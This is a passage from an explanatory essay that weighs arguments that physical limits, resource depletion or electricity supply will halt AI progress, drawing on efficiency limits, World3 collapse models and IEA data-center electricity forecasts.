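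Real machines will use well above that minimum. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) estimates that storing a bit reliably takes 10 to 100 times the Landauer energy. *Learning optimal erasure of a Static Random Access Memory* (Basile and Proesmans, 2024) cites theoretical results suggesting that the energy needed to erase a bit rises in proportion to the speed. Even with unlimited time, erasure may not reach the Landauer limit. *Thermodynamic Constraints in Dynamic Random-Access Memory Cells* (2025) reports that in an experiment with ordinary memory cells, erasure used more energy than the limit no matter how slowly it was done.

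Ho and colleagues therefore estimated a practical ceiling on the efficiency of conventional silicon chips. They added the energy for switching transistors to the energy for charging the wires between them. They chose a plausible range for each input, such as voltage or wire length, and drew thousands of random combinations from those ranges. Their central estimate is about 200 times the efficiency of an H100, with a one-standard-deviation range of about 40 to 1,000 times.

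Such a ceiling would eventually affect the cost of computing. Ho and colleagues calculate that the electricity to run an H100 for five years cost about $3,000, while the chip itself cost $30,000. If chips keep getting cheaper but stop getting more efficient, electricity will become the main cost of computing. This supports the claim that energy limits will slow AI's growth.

The Landauer limit applies only to operations that destroy information, so reversible computing, which avoids erasing bits, could in principle use less energy. Stiefel and Coggan doubt that it can run fast enough, and Ho and colleagues leave it out because it would require substantially redesigned hardware.

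### How much room is left

In *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, a 2025 paper for the research organization Forethought, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill add up how much effective compute can still grow. They find room for about 13 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) in software, 6 in chip technology and 5 in chip production on Earth, or 24 altogether.

The software estimate also starts from the brain. Davidson and colleagues assume that a person's learning over a lifetime takes 10²⁴ calculations. They guess that training GPT-6 would take 10²⁹, assuming that the jump from GPT-2 to GPT-4 repeats. If each calculation were equally useful in both, people would learn 100,000 times more efficiently than GPT-6, or five orders of magnitude. They add another 4 to 12 for improvements on the brain, which learns from a haphazard mix of experience and evolved under tight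 biological constraints. The total is 9 to 17 orders of magnitude, with a midpoint of 13.

This is the weakest of their three estimates. If a model trained with 10²⁶ calculations, a typical recent figure, already learned as much as a person, the first gap would be two orders of magnitude instead of five, and the midpoint would fall to 10 orders. The further 4 to 12 orders come from unpublished work by Davidson. But even an improvement of a few orders of magnitude would weaken the resource argument, because better software needs no extra power plants or copper.

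They take Ho and colleagues' 200-fold gain, or about two orders of magnitude, as the limit for present chip designs. They then ask how close a new kind of chip could come to the Landauer limit. They assume that each operation on 8-bit numbers erases 10 bits, which permits 3 × 10¹⁹ operations per joule. Chips in early 2025 managed about 10¹³, leaving room for a 3-million-fold gain, or about six orders of magnitude. This figure leaves out the extra energy needed for speed and reliability, so it is a physical upper limit and should not be used as an engineering target.

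The production estimate is based on two assumed increases. AI's share of the world's electricity, estimated at 0.1–0.3%, could grow a hundredfold, and solar power on Earth could multiply the energy people capture by 3,000. Together these give a factor of 300,000, or about five orders of magnitude. The first increase needs no growth in the world's energy supply, though it would take a great deal of energy away from other users. The second would require capturing about a third of all the sunlight that reaches the planet. Solar collectors in space could add another nine orders of magnitude.

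Davidson and colleagues call this a rough research note and say they are less confident than usual in its methods. They also leave out regulation, diminishing returns and other obstacles that could stop progress much sooner. Their estimates are too imprecise to predict anything, but someone who believes physics is about to stop AI would have to show that the estimates are wrong by many factors of ten.

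### Moving data and removing heat

Tim Dettmers believes that the useful limits are much closer. He is a computer scientist known for methods that let large models run on less hardware, so he knows the engineering well. In *Why AGI Will Not Happen*, an essay of December 2025, Dettmers argues that people who expect AI to keep improving forget that computation is physical. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do everything people can, and he includes physical work.)

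A processor has to bring data together before it can compute with them. Smaller transistors reduce the resources needed for arithmetic, but they do much less to reduce those needed to move data, which he says grow with the square of the distance. Most of a chip's area already goes to memory. A manufacturer could easily put far more arithmetic units on a chip, but memory could not supply them with data fast enough.

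The figures that Ho and colleagues collected support him on this. A 16-bit operation takes about 0.15 picojoules, while fetching one bit from a chip's main memory takes about 5 picojoules. Fetching a 16-bit number therefore takes over 500 times as much energy as one operation on it. Designers reduce the energy spent on fetching by reusing each number many times. Ho and colleagues' ceiling assumes wires as short as those inside an arithmetic unit, so heavy memory traffic could leave less room for improvement than their 200-fold estimate.

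Dettmers also claims that GPUs stopped improving in performance per dollar around 2018. He says later gains came from features that manufacturers could add only once, such as faster memory and calculations on 16-bit, then 8-bit, then 4-bit numbers. He expects improvements at the level of whole racks to run out in 2026 or 2027. He argues that steady progress in AI needs exponentially growing resources, and that better chips no longer offset the cost. He predicted that scaling would continue for one more year, perhaps two. He also argues that a superintelligence could not avoid these limits by redesigning its hardware, because the designs are already close to the physical optimum.

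Dan Fu, who leads work on GPU software at the cloud company Together AI, replied that the industry uses its existing chips inefficiently. Together AI's *Research POV* (2025) reports that leading training runs often use only about 20% of a chip's theoretical capacity, and inference often uses less than 10%. The company sells computing, so it has an interest in this conclusion. Dettmers could answer that the arithmetic units are idle because they are waiting for data, which supports his argument. But software that moved data more efficiently could recover some of this unused capacity without new hardware.

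Frontier models kept improving in 2026, which counts against his suggestion that Google's Gemini might signal a plateau, though the two years he allowed have not yet passed. He also writes that Moonshot AI and Z.ai, two small Chinese developers, reached frontier performance without great resources. If they did, expensive hardware is less of an obstacle than the rest of his argument requires. He expects AI to spread throughout the economy as computers and the internet did, so he is mostly arguing against AGI and runaway self-improvement.

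Heat makes the problem of moving data harder. In a comment on *The Kelvin Limit* (2026), a blog post about AI's waste heat, Matt Klusas recalls a calculation that Zhirnov and colleagues published in 2003. They imagined switches packed as tightly as physics allows, each using the minimum energy per bit. The array would give off 5 to 10 million watts per square centimeter, compared with about 6,000 for the surface of the Sun and about 86 for an H100. Nobody could cool such an array, so heat removal would limit how tightly switches could be packed even if every switch were perfectly efficient.

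Engineers can spread the switches out or run them more slowly, so this limits the density of computing but does not by itself limit the total. But spreading them out makes data travel farther, which is the problem Dettmers worries about. Even light travels only 16 centimeters during one tick of an H100's clock. Designers have to trade heat against distance, and no improvement in transistors removes both problems.

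### Heating the planet

Waste heat also has to leave the Earth. Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration*, argue that if computing keeps growing exponentially, the planet's finite capacity for heat will become AI's main bottleneck in the coming decades. Their sequel, *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration, Part II* (2026), gives 6.5 years until ecological collapse, or 4 to 5 if AI grows unchecked.

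Zhu and Zhu assume that another 0.3°C of warming would bring the world to a critical threshold of 1.5°C. They multiply that increase by the heat needed to warm the climate system by one degree, 4.76 × 10²³ joules, and get a remaining allowance of 1.42 × 10²³ joules. The Earth is gaining about 2.19 × 10²² joules a year, which would use up the allowance in 6.5 years.

The division is correct, but the 2.19 × 10²² joules are the Earth's energy imbalance, not human waste heat. The imbalance is the difference between the sunlight the planet absorbs and the heat it radiates into space, and greenhouse gases are its main cause. Zhu and Zhu acknowledge that carbon emissions are the main driver and that heat from AI is "currently a minor factor". Their equation nevertheless treats the whole imbalance as human waste heat plus heat from computing, minus whatever AI saves.

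*AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (Nachtrieb and Smith, 2026) puts the world's energy demand at 633 exajoules (6.33 × 10²⁰ joules) a year. Nearly all of that becomes heat, and it equals about 3% of the imbalance. At that rate, human waste heat would take over 220 years to use up the allowance, even if none of it escaped into space. Data centers' electricity use in 2025 was less than one ten-thousandth of the imbalance.

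The shorter countdown is even less plausible. AI's heat would have to average 10 to 21 times the world's entire present energy use, starting immediately, to cut 6.5 years to 4 or 5. AI can add to global warming, but for now it does so mainly through carbon dioxide from power plants. Zhu and Zhu do not think AI must fail. They want developers to direct it toward cutting waste and reducing the greenhouse effect.

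Waste heat becomes a hard limit if energy use grows for long enough. Nachtrieb and Smith calculate when it would bring the Earth's surface to 100°C, which they call the Kelvin Limit. This would take 67 years if total energy demand grew by 15% a year, the recent rate for data centers, and about 1,000 years if it grew by 1%. People would die long before the surface got that hot, so the practical limit comes earlier.

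The 67-year estimate applies the growth rate of one small industry to all the energy people use. If only data centers' energy use grew 15% a year from its 2025 level, their heat would take about 63 years to equal the Earth's present energy imbalance and about 106 years to reach the Kelvin Limit. Both limits are a good reason to think that such growth cannot last, but they are too far off to stop a technology that might transform the economy in the 2030s.

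### Distance and speed

We can use physics to calculate how far present machines are from hard limits. They are roughly 200-fold from the limit for conventional silicon and a few million-fold from the minimum energy needed to erase bits. To show that transformative AI cannot be built, we would also need to know the least computing it could require. Nobody knows that amount, and Stiefel and Coggan's simulated brain is a poor substitute for it.

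The distance to a physical limit is also a poor guide to how fast industry can move toward it. Ho and colleagues report that GPU efficiency had doubled about every 2.7 years. At that pace, another 200-fold gain would take about 21 years, but no law of physics guarantees that the pace will continue. A company can also run out of power next year because it cannot get an electrical transformer, even if its chips use millions of times the Landauer minimum.

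## Models of resource depletion and industrial decline

AI needs an industrial economy to produce its chips and data centers, and that economy might shrink even if physics does not constrain AI much. Many collapse writers expect AI to fail for this reason. The best-known formal account of such a decline is World3, the computer model behind *The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 book that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology wrote for the Club of Rome. People have argued for half a century over whether World3 is right about the economy. Even if it is, the decline would not necessarily stop AI.

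### How World3 turns depletion into decline

World3 tracks a few world totals from 1900 to 2100, including population, industrial capital (factories and machines), farmland, pollution and non-renewable resources. Capital drives growth because it produces output, and people invest part of that output in more capital. In *A Synopsis*, a summary of their book's 30-year update, Meadows, Randers and Meadows explain that depletion breaks this loop. As resources become harder to obtain, the economy diverts capital to extracting them, which leaves less to invest in industry. Industrial output falls, and services and farming decline with it.

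Growth can reverse while plenty of resources remain in the ground if extracting them ties up too much capital. Suppose, for illustration, that an economy has 100 units of capital, of which 5 wear out each year. Each unit outside extraction makes 0.3 units of goods a year, and people reinvest a quarter of those goods. If extraction takes 5% of the capital, new investment is about 7 units and the economy grows. If extraction takes 40%, new investment is only 4.5 units, less than what wears out. The economy starts to shrink once extraction takes more than a third of the capital.

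In the "business as usual" run, growth stops a few decades into this century and population peaks around 2030. Doubling the resources and postponing the rise in extraction costs lets industry grow for 20 more years, until pollution damages harvests and health. If technology also advances rapidly, industrial output still starts to fall around 2040 because the technology becomes too expensive.

World3 treats the whole planet as one economy, so it cannot show whether chip factories would shrink faster or slower than car factories. But it suggests that if depletion were already constraining industry, extraction should be diverting capital from newer industries. The IEA reports that five technology companies now invest more than the whole world does in oil and gas production. The largest technology companies spent over $400 billion in 2025, and the agency expects that to rise another 75% in 2026.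 So far, then, depletion has not deprived AI of capital, though this is a rough test, since low investment in oil today could cause a shortage later.

### Adding data centers to World3

Guliyeva, Bhardwaj and Becker (2025), in *Exploring the Viability of the Updated World3 Model*, asked whether World3 could represent large-scale computing. They changed only the pollution sector of the 2004 version. Their version allocates a share of industrial output to AI. They multiply this spending by the carbon emissions and toxic electronic waste produced per unit of spending, convert the result into World3's pollution units, and add it to the pollution from industry and farming. The per-unit rates fall over time as computing becomes more efficient, but only to a minimum level.

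In the World3 run with AI, the stock of long-lived pollution peaked later and 4% higher than in the baseline run without AI. It was 22% above the baseline in 2060 and 45% above it in 2100. Humanity's ecological footprint, which World3 measures as the land needed for crops, cities and absorbing pollution, ended the century 11% higher.

These results concern AI's effect on the planet and show little about the reverse, because Guliyeva and colleagues left resource depletion, industrial output and labor productivity as they were. They set AI spending as a share of industrial output, so it falls by assumption when output falls. They had first tried to build a separate AI sector starting in 2020, but gave up because it needed too much data. They call their results a proof of concept and warn that new evidence could change every coefficient by a factor of ten.

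They also propose a fuller model, with separate stocks for AI capital, computing capacity and critical materials. In one of the scenarios they suggest for future work, shortages of raw materials hold back AI. The resource argument needs a simulation of that kind, but they did not run one.

### Overshoot and collapse as a map

*Limits to AI Growth* (Bhardwaj, Alexander and Becker, 2025) applies the same school of thought to AI, using diagrams instead of equations. An arrow in these diagrams means that a change in one thing raises or lowers another. For example, better models attract investment, which pays for more hardware, which makes models better still. The paper identifies six barriers to this growth: diminishing returns, a shortage of training data, poor profits, a shortage of energy, accountability for environmental damage, and organized resistance.

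In the simplest pattern, growth slows and levels off at what the environment can support. In "overshoot and collapse", the growing activity also damages what supports it. For example, a fishing fleet that takes too many cod leaves fewer to breed, so the catch falls below what a smaller fleet could have sustained indefinitely.

Bhardwaj and colleagues think AI could follow this pattern in two ways. AI-written text could spoil the data that future models learn from, which was also Heinberg's main worry. Data centers could also damage the climate, air and fresh water. But their diagram has no arrow from environmental damage back to AI's growth, because they believe nobody holds the companies accountable for the damage. It could therefore be severe without slowing AI, at least until it disrupted the wider economy.

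For energy, Bhardwaj and colleagues use a pattern called "shifting the burden". Companies short of power build more plants, which relieves the shortage but makes them more dependent on growing supplies and distracts them from developing AI that needs less power. The researchers accept that such responses let AI keep growing for a time, but they don't estimate how long, because their map is qualitative and doesn't simulate dates. The map is useful for finding feedbacks that a forecast might miss, but "temporary" growth could last three years or fifty, and transformative AI might arrive in the meantime.

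### Energy returns and electricity for data centers

Other collapse writers attribute industrial decline to a falling energy return on investment (EROI). Society keeps a share of 1 − 1/EROI of the energy produced, so suppliers must produce more than a data center uses. The table shows how much they would have to produce to deliver the 8.76 TWh that a 1 GW site uses in a year.

| EROI | Energy produced (TWh) | Increase compared with an EROI of 20 |
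|---|---|---|
| 20 | 9.2 | none |
| 10 | 9.7 | 6% |
| 5 | 11.0 | 19% |
| 3 | 13.1 | 43% |
| 2 | 17.5 | 90% |

A large fall in energy return on investment, from 20 to 5, would add less than a fifth to the energy that must be produced to run a data center. The AI industry has already coped with much larger increases in demand, since the capacity of specialized AI data centers more than tripled in 18 months, according to the IEA. The greater danger is to the rest of society, which would have 16% less net energy if total production stayed the same. AI's suppliers depend on that energy too.

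Norway and Cavalié point out that the net energy cliff applies to a whole society's EROI, which also counts the energy spent on infrastructure, labor and supporting industries. This figure is much lower than the EROI for energy delivered to the user. The EROI of the solar farm or gas plant that powers a data center is therefore the wrong figure for judging this danger.

Analysts disagree on whether a switch to renewables would push society toward the energy cliff. Hagens doubts that renewables can now return more energy than fossil fuels, and Ahmed, in *The Fossil Fuel Energy Cliff and the Great Oversimplification*, accuses him of ignoring the best research. The comparison depends heavily on where analysts measure the energy return. Brockway, Owen and Brand-Correa (2019) note in *Estimation of global final-stage energy-return-on-investment for fossil fuels* that published ratios for oil,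 coal and gas are typically above 25 but describe fuel as it leaves the ground.

*Estimation of useful-stage energy returns on investment for fossil fuels* (Aramendia, Brockway and colleagues, 2024) puts the average energy return on investment (EROI) of fossil fuels at about 8.5 for energy delivered to users and 3.5 for the heat, light and motion that users get from it. Renewable electricity would need an EROI of only 4.6 to match fossil fuels on the second measure, and published estimates for wind and solar are higher on average, even with allowances for storage.

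The 4.6 figure is low partly because gasoline engines waste so much fuel. Data centers run on electricity whatever its source, so they don't gain from replacing those engines. Still, at an EROI of 4.6, a 1 GW site would need 11.2 TWh of production a year, compared with 9.9 at the fossil average of 8.5. Aramendia and colleagues warn that the published wind and solar figures may leave out some of the energy invested, and cite a study in which fuller accounting raised the estimate of energy use by 13–33%. An increase of a third would cut an EROI of 10 to 7.5, still well above 4.6.

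### Oil and renewable substitutes

The same disagreement came up on LessWrong, an online forum where people often discuss AI, in the thread *What is the probability that future AI development will be seriously delayed*. The original poster argued that data centers need energy to run and oil to mine, ship and process their materials. A reader replied that oil is mainly a transport fuel and rarely generates electricity, so coal and gas are the better comparison. The reader also said that the world had built 632 GW of generating capacity in the previous year, of which only 47 GW was non-renewable.

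Solar power addresses the problem of running data centers well, but the problem of building and replacing them less well. Mines and cargo ships still burn oil, and chemical companies use it as a raw material for plastics and solvents. More solar farms will not help until these industries can replace oil. A fall in oil production could therefore make data centers harder to build and replace, even if existing ones had all the electricity they needed.

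Chipmakers could probably outbid most other users for the remaining oil, but as with electricity, this would not save them if their own suppliers went bankrupt.

A reader on LessWrong objected that none of World3's scenarios lets renewable resources replace non-renewable ones, and that the model leaves out how rising prices make people look for substitutes. Meadows and colleagues had already partly answered this. They assume that markets move capital to where it is needed almost without delay, and they include some substitution. Collapse usually follows anyway in their scenarios, because every adjustment uses up capital.

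World3 is harder to defend on renewable energy. Berndt Warm, who takes the model seriously and has run it himself, agrees that it leaves renewables out. His paper *A New Calculation of Global Trends. Are we Close to Collapse?* (2026) reports that Jorgen Randers, one of World3's creators, included them in a separate projection in 2012 and expected industrial output to peak around 2045. Warm is less hopeful because renewables have mostly added to fossil fuels so far, and he is not sure that an industrial world could run on renewables alone.

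### When the decline would come

Three later studies compared World3 with real-world data. One of them, Herrington's *Update to limits to growth* (2021), found that the scenarios with doubled resources and rapid technological development fit best. In both, growth stops within about a decade of the study, but Herrington writes that it is unclear from World3 whether the subsequent decline becomes a collapse.

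In *Recalibration of limits to growth*, Nebel, Kling and colleagues (2023) considered adjusting 35 of World3's settings to match about 50 years of data. Their recalibration reduced the overall error by 18% compared with the business-as-usual scenario. In the recalibrated model, resource depletion causes a collapse between 2024 and 2030.

Warm reran this version in January 2026 because the slump it implied by 2025 had not happened. He blamed the failed forecast on data distorted by the pandemic. He raised the starting stock of resources from 1.3 to 1.55 trillion tons so that the model's industrial output would track world motor vehicle production. The rerun put the industrial peak at about the present, but he admits that vehicle production could still fit any of the three resource stocks he tried.

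The table puts the dates side by side. Those for 1972, 1975 and 2012 come from Warm's list.

| Projection | Peak of industrial output |
|---|---|
| 1972, business as usual | 2010 |
| 1972, doubled resources | 2025 |
| 1975, reference run | about 2018 |
| 1975, doubled resources | about 2035 |
| 2004, rapid technology | about 2040 |
| 2012, Randers, with renewables | about 2045 |
| 2021, Herrington's best-fitting runs | about 2030 |
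| 2023, Nebel and colleagues | about 2023 |
| 2026, Warm | about 2026 |

Nebel and colleagues warn readers not to rely on the timing of the peak. They also say that World3 holds only while the curves are rising, because people would reorganize the economy during a collapse. This second warning is a serious problem for anyone using World3 to predict the end of AI, because such a prediction depends on what happens during the decline, including which industries fail first.

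Even if the dates are right, a peak in 2035 or 2045 would come too late to prevent transformative AI that would otherwise arrive in 2032. The decline could then only shrink or end the AI industry. Amodei expects powerful AI sooner than 2032, and many others expect it later.

If industrial output peaked in 2026, the effect on AI by 2032 would depend on how fast output fell over those six years. A fall of 3% a year would leave it 17% lower. Output doubled about every 19 years between 1930 and 2000, and at that pace a 17% fall would undo about five years of growth, returning the world to a level at which it was already making advanced chips. A fall of 10% a year would cut output by 47% and undo about 17 years of growth. Many more suppliers would probably fail in that case, and transformative AI might never be built. Anyone who argues that an early peak means advanced AI cannot be built therefore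 has to defend either a very steep decline or one that hits the chip industry unusually hard.

A shrinking economy would also have less money to invest in AI. If spending kept growing by 75% a year, the rate the IEA expects for 2026, it would soon reach any ceiling, and halving the ceiling would mean reaching it only about 15 months sooner. AI would then stop growing at half the size it could otherwise have reached. Whether this prevented transformative AI or only slowed it would depend on how much computing such AI needs, and better software keeps reducing that amount.

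World3 better supports the claim that AI cannot be sustained than the claim that it cannot be built, because an AI economy would have to keep replacing its chips while the industries that make them declined. But in the rapid-technology run, Meadows and colleagues describe a high-tech world in 2100 where people live about as well as they did in 2000, and a smaller AI industry might survive there.

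Transformative AI would also change the economy that World3 describes. It might find substitutes for scarce materials faster, or it might speed up extraction and cause earlier depletion, as Heinberg feared. World3 keeps the relationships between its variables fixed, so it cannot show which effect would be larger.

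## Data-center electricity use: past forecasts and measured demand

Judging whether AI in particular will run short of electricity requires an estimate of how much electricity computers use and how fast that use is growing, which World3 does not provide. Analysts have published such estimates since the 1990s, and some of the best-known were far too high.

### Forecasts from 1999 to 2024

In May 1999 Peter Huber and Mark Mills wrote in *Forbes* that the internet already used about 8% of American electricity and that half of the grid could be powering the digital economy within ten years. Their article, *Dig More Coal, the PCs Are Coming*, drew on a longer report that Mills had written for the Greening Earth Society, which coal-burning utilities financed. Huber and Mills wanted the country to build more power plants and were not warning that shortages would stop the internet.

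Mills had multiplied the number of devices of each kind by the power he thought each one drew and the hours people used it. The method was reasonable, but many of the inputs were much too high. He allowed about 1,000 watts for a home computer and its accessories, when most drew less than 200. Jonathan Koomey and colleagues at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory revised the inputs the same year, which cut the total from 295 TWh to 36, or from 8% of American electricity to about 1%. The ten-year forecast of half was even further off. In 2010 data centers used roughly 2% of American electricity, and the total would still have been far below half with every home and office computer included.

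In *On Global Electricity Usage of Communication Technology* (2015), Anders Andrae and Tomas Edler of Huawei projected data traffic to 2030 and multiplied it by the electricity used per unit of traffic, which they assumed would fall by a fixed percentage each year. In their worst case, communication technology of all kinds would use 51% of the world's electricity in 2030, compared with 21% in their expected case and 8% in their best case. Data centers alone would use about 7,900 TWh in the worst case, 3,000 TWh in the expected case and 1,100 TWh in the best case.

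The cases are so far apart because small differences in yearly rates compound. If traffic grows by 25% a year and the electricity used per unit of traffic falls by 10% a year, total use grows almost sixfold in 15 years. If the electricity per unit falls by 20% a year instead, total use stays flat. The International Energy Agency (IEA) now expects data centers to use about 1,000 TWh in 2030, a third of Andrae and Edler's expected case and slightly less than their best case.

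Masanet, Shehabi and colleagues (2020), in *Recalibrating global data center energy-use estimates*, estimated how many servers, storage drives and network switches the world's data centers contained, how much power each kind drew, and how much more electricity cooling used. From these figures, they calculated that data centers used 194 TWh in 2010 and 205 TWh in 2018, a rise of 6%, while the amount of computing grew about 6.5-fold. They thought computing could double again with almost no extra electricity if efficiency kept improving as fast as before.

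That did not happen, and electricity use has since more than doubled. But forecasters have also kept overshooting. In January 2024 the IEA wrote that data centers, AI and cryptocurrency together could use more than 1,000 TWh in 2026, up from about 460 TWh in 2022. That figure was near the top of its range, which started at about 620 TWh. The agency's later figures exclude cryptocurrency and put data centers at 485 TWh in 2025. Even with another year of fast growth and a generous allowance for cryptocurrency, the 2026 total will be well below 1,000 TWh.

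People who think today's worries about AI are overblown often cite this record. It is a good reason to distrust forecasts that extend a single growth rate for ten or fifteen years, but not to expect electricity use to stay flat. The people who corrected Huber and Mills counted machines, and the same kind of count now shows use rising quickly.

### Why use stayed flat and then climbed

In the period that Masanet and colleagues studied, computing grew by about 26% a year and the energy used per unit of computing fell by about 20% a year. Multiplying 1.26 by 0.80 gives 1.01, so the two trends almost cancelled out, though nothing guaranteed that they would.

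Much of the saving came from removing waste, which companies could do only once. Around 2010, many companies ran a separate server for each program, and most of these servers did very little work while still drawing a large part of their full power. Virtualization software then let one server run many programs at once, so companies could do far more computing with few additional machines.

They also moved their work from their own server rooms to the cloud companies' huge data centers, which cool computers more efficiently. Engineers measure this with power usage effectiveness (PUE), the total electricity a site uses divided by the amount that reaches the computers. *Key Questions on Energy and AI*, an IEA special report (Spencer and Singh, 2026), puts the average PUE in 2025 at 1.89 for sites that ordinary companies run for themselves and 1.13 for the cloud companies' largest sites. Moving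 the same servers from the first kind of site to the second would save 40% of the electricity.

PUE cannot fall below 1, so a site at 1.13 has little overhead left to cut. Spencer and Singh expect the world average to improve from 1.38 in 2025 to 1.29 in 2030. This would reduce the electricity needed for a given computing load by between 6% and 7%, which is small compared with a doubling of demand.

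AI then added a kind of computing that grows much faster than the older kind. According to the IEA, electricity use rose by 50% at AI-focused data centers in 2025, compared with 17% at all data centers. Leading AI chips have done 30–40% more computing per watt each year, on average, so electricity use rises when AI computing grows faster than that. If the chips in use improved at the usual pace, a 50% rise in electricity use means AI computing roughly doubled in a year.

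The rise began before the AI boom, though. Shehabi and colleagues (2024) estimated in the Lawrence Berkeley laboratory's *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* that American data centers used 76 TWh in 2018 and 176 TWh in 2023, when they accounted for 4.4% of the country's electricity use. OpenAI released ChatGPT only in November 2022, so ordinary cloud services and earlier uses of AI must account for much of that increase. Spencer and Singh put worldwide data-center use at 360 TWh in 2023, 416 in 2024 and 485 in 2025.

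### How the IEA counts

Nobody meters the world's data centers as a group, so even the 2025 figure for their electricity use is an estimate. Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta used about 110 TWh in 2024, roughly a quarter of the data-center total. The IEA had to estimate Amazon's share from its water figures. Spencer and Singh describe data on the industry as patchy.

The IEA's model therefore starts with shipments of servers, using a method that the Lawrence Berkeley laboratory developed over two decades. From the shipments and the typical life of a server, the analysts estimate how many are running. They then calculate the average power that each one draws:

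average power = (maximum power − idle power) × utilization + idle power

Utilization is the share of a server's capacity that is in use. For example, suppose a server draws 10 kilowatts at full load and 2 kilowatts when idle. At half its capacity, it draws 6 kilowatts on average. The analysts add the power drawn by storage and network equipment, then multiply the total by the PUE to include cooling and other overheads. At a PUE of 1.3, the site would use 7.8 kilowatts for this server.

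This is a better basis for a forecast than data traffic, because chips have to be ordered and made before anyone can plug them in. The model's main weakness is that it relies on the computer industry's own five-year shipment projections, so any error in them carries over into the electricity figure.

### From 485 to 1,000 TWh

The IEA has published two projections this year for data-center electricity use in 2030. In April, the base case in Spencer and Singh was 945 TWh. In November, the agency's annual *World Energy Outlook* projected roughly 1,000 TWh, according to Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026). The November figure is from the Stated Policies Scenario. Evans's *IEA* (Carbon Brief, 2026) explains that this scenario includes policies that governments have firmly developed, even if they are not yet in force, but does not assume that governments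 will keep their pledges.

| | 2025 | 2030, April base case | 2030, November scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity use (TWh) | 485 | 945 | 1,000 |
| Average power (GW) | 55 | 108 | 114 |
| Growth per year from 2025 | | 14.3% | 15.6% |
| Share of world electricity use | 1.7% | 2.8% | 3.0% |

The average power is the yearly total divided by 8.76, the number of terawatt-hours in a gigawatt-year. The shares are percentages of world electricity consumption, which is 28,600 TWh for 2025 in the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* (2026) and 33,600 TWh for 2030 in Down To Earth's *Global electricity demand set to surge through 2030*, an account of an earlier IEA forecast. Power plants generate somewhat more than the world consumes, because they use some electricity themselves and power lines lose some, so data centers' share of generation is a little smaller.

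In the April base case, AI-focused data centers account for about two-thirds of the increase. Their use more than triples to about 465 TWh in 2030, which implies about 150 TWh in 2025, so they add a little over 310 of the extra 460 TWh. Their share of the world's electricity rises from about 0.5% to 1.4%. AI's true share could be higher or lower, because some AI runs in conventional data centers and AI-focused sites can do other work.

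All data centers together used 485 TWh of electricity in 2025, or 1.75 exajoules. That is about 0.3% of the 633 exajoules that Nachtrieb and Smith give for world demand for energy of all kinds. Even if generating each unit of electricity took two and a half units of fuel, the share would be about 0.7%. Kolasi and Damiani's estimate of 1.1% for AI alone therefore looks too high, unless it includes much more than the energy used to run data centers.

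The supply of electricity is also growing much faster than data centers' use of it. According to the IEA's *Electricity demand is set to grow strongly through 2030*, renewable generation will rise by about 1,000 TWh each year, with solar supplying over 600 TWh of that increase. The increase in data centers' use over five years, about 515 TWh, is smaller than one year's increase in solar output.

Data centers account for a small share of the growth in electricity demand, so AI would be only a small part of the reason if supply failed to keep up. Down To Earth reports a forecast that world demand will grow by about 1,100 TWh a year, with data centers accounting for about 103 TWh of this, or 9%. Bloomberg's *Global 2025 Power Demand Rose as EV, Data Centers Grew, IEA Says* (2026) reports that factories, household appliances and commercial buildings contributed most to the growth in demand in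 2025.

### How wrong the projection could be

Spencer and Singh give a base case and three alternatives. In the Lift-Off case, people adopt AI faster and manufacturers end the shortages. In the Headwinds case, AI earns less than investors hoped and local obstacles delay construction. The High Efficiency case has the same demand for AI as the base case, but models are smaller and more efficient.

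| Case | 2030 (TWh) | 2035 (TWh) |
|---|---|---|
| Lift-Off | 1,008 | 1,637 |
| Base | 945 | 1,193 |
| High Efficiency | 868 | 1,013 |
| Headwinds | 833 | 942 |

The cases are close together in 2030 because the supply of equipment limits how fast companies can build data centers. Analysts estimate that current production of high-bandwidth memory is enough for at most 25 GW of AI servers a year through 2027, about what the base case adds. The November figure of 1,000 TWh is almost as high as April's Lift-Off case. The range is much wider by 2035, but even in the Lift-Off case, data centers' electricity use that year would equal less than 5% of the world's expected total for 2030.

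The IEA's analysts discount developers' plans heavily. Planned data-center projects in the Middle East total almost 10 GW, but the base case includes only 0.7 GW there in 2030. If a few of those projects go ahead on time, the regional forecast will be far too low, though the world total would change much less proportionally.

The projection already accounts for shortages of memory, electrical equipment and grid connections, so it cannot show that AI will avoid them. It is consistent with the claim that limits will slow AI's growth, but hard to reconcile with the claim that AI's electricity demand will soon exceed the world's supply.

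A rough check is to ignore the shortages and assume that electricity use by AI-focused data centers keeps growing by 50% a year, as it did in 2025, instead of the roughly 25% in the base case. It would then reach about 1,140 TWh in 2030. Conventional data centers would bring the total to about 1,620 TWh, just under 5% of world electricity. If the same growth continued and world demand kept rising by 3.6% a year, AI would use about a tenth of the world's electricity in 2033 and more than a fifth in 2035. At that pace, the general supply of electricity would become a serious constraint in the mid-2030s. By then, AI companies would have more than 50 times as much electricity as in 2025, and better chips.

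Expensive electricity would probably not stop them sooner. A cutting-edge AI data center, including its computers, costs $40,000 to $50,000 per kilowatt, five to ten times as much as a nuclear power plant. At an illustrative 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, supplying one kilowatt continuously for five years costs about $4,400. Doubling that price would add only 8–10% to the combined cost of building the site and powering it for five years. Raising money from investors could be a tighter constraint. Spencer and Singh calculate that the growth they project will cost $3.9 trillion between 2026 and 2030, more than the technology companies can fund on their own.

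None of these cases includes transformative AI. Spencer and Singh separately take estimates that AI will make the world economy 1.3–3.8% larger in 2035 than it would otherwise be, and calculate that this would raise world energy demand by 0.9–2.6%. That increase would probably exceed the electricity used by the data centers themselves. Transformative AI would have far larger effects on energy demand, in either direction, and a model built on five years of server shipments cannot estimate their size. The model is more useful for judging whether electricity will run out before such AI arrives.

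### Capacity and consumption

In *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), Epoch AI and the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a research organization that works with American power companies, estimated that the power capacity needed for AI in the United States could grow from about 5 GW in 2025 to more than 50 GW in 2030. The largest single training runs drew about 100 to 150 MW in 2025, and the power they needed was more than doubling each year because developers were increasing the computing for each run faster than chips were becoming more efficient. By 2030 the largest could need 4 to 16 GW.

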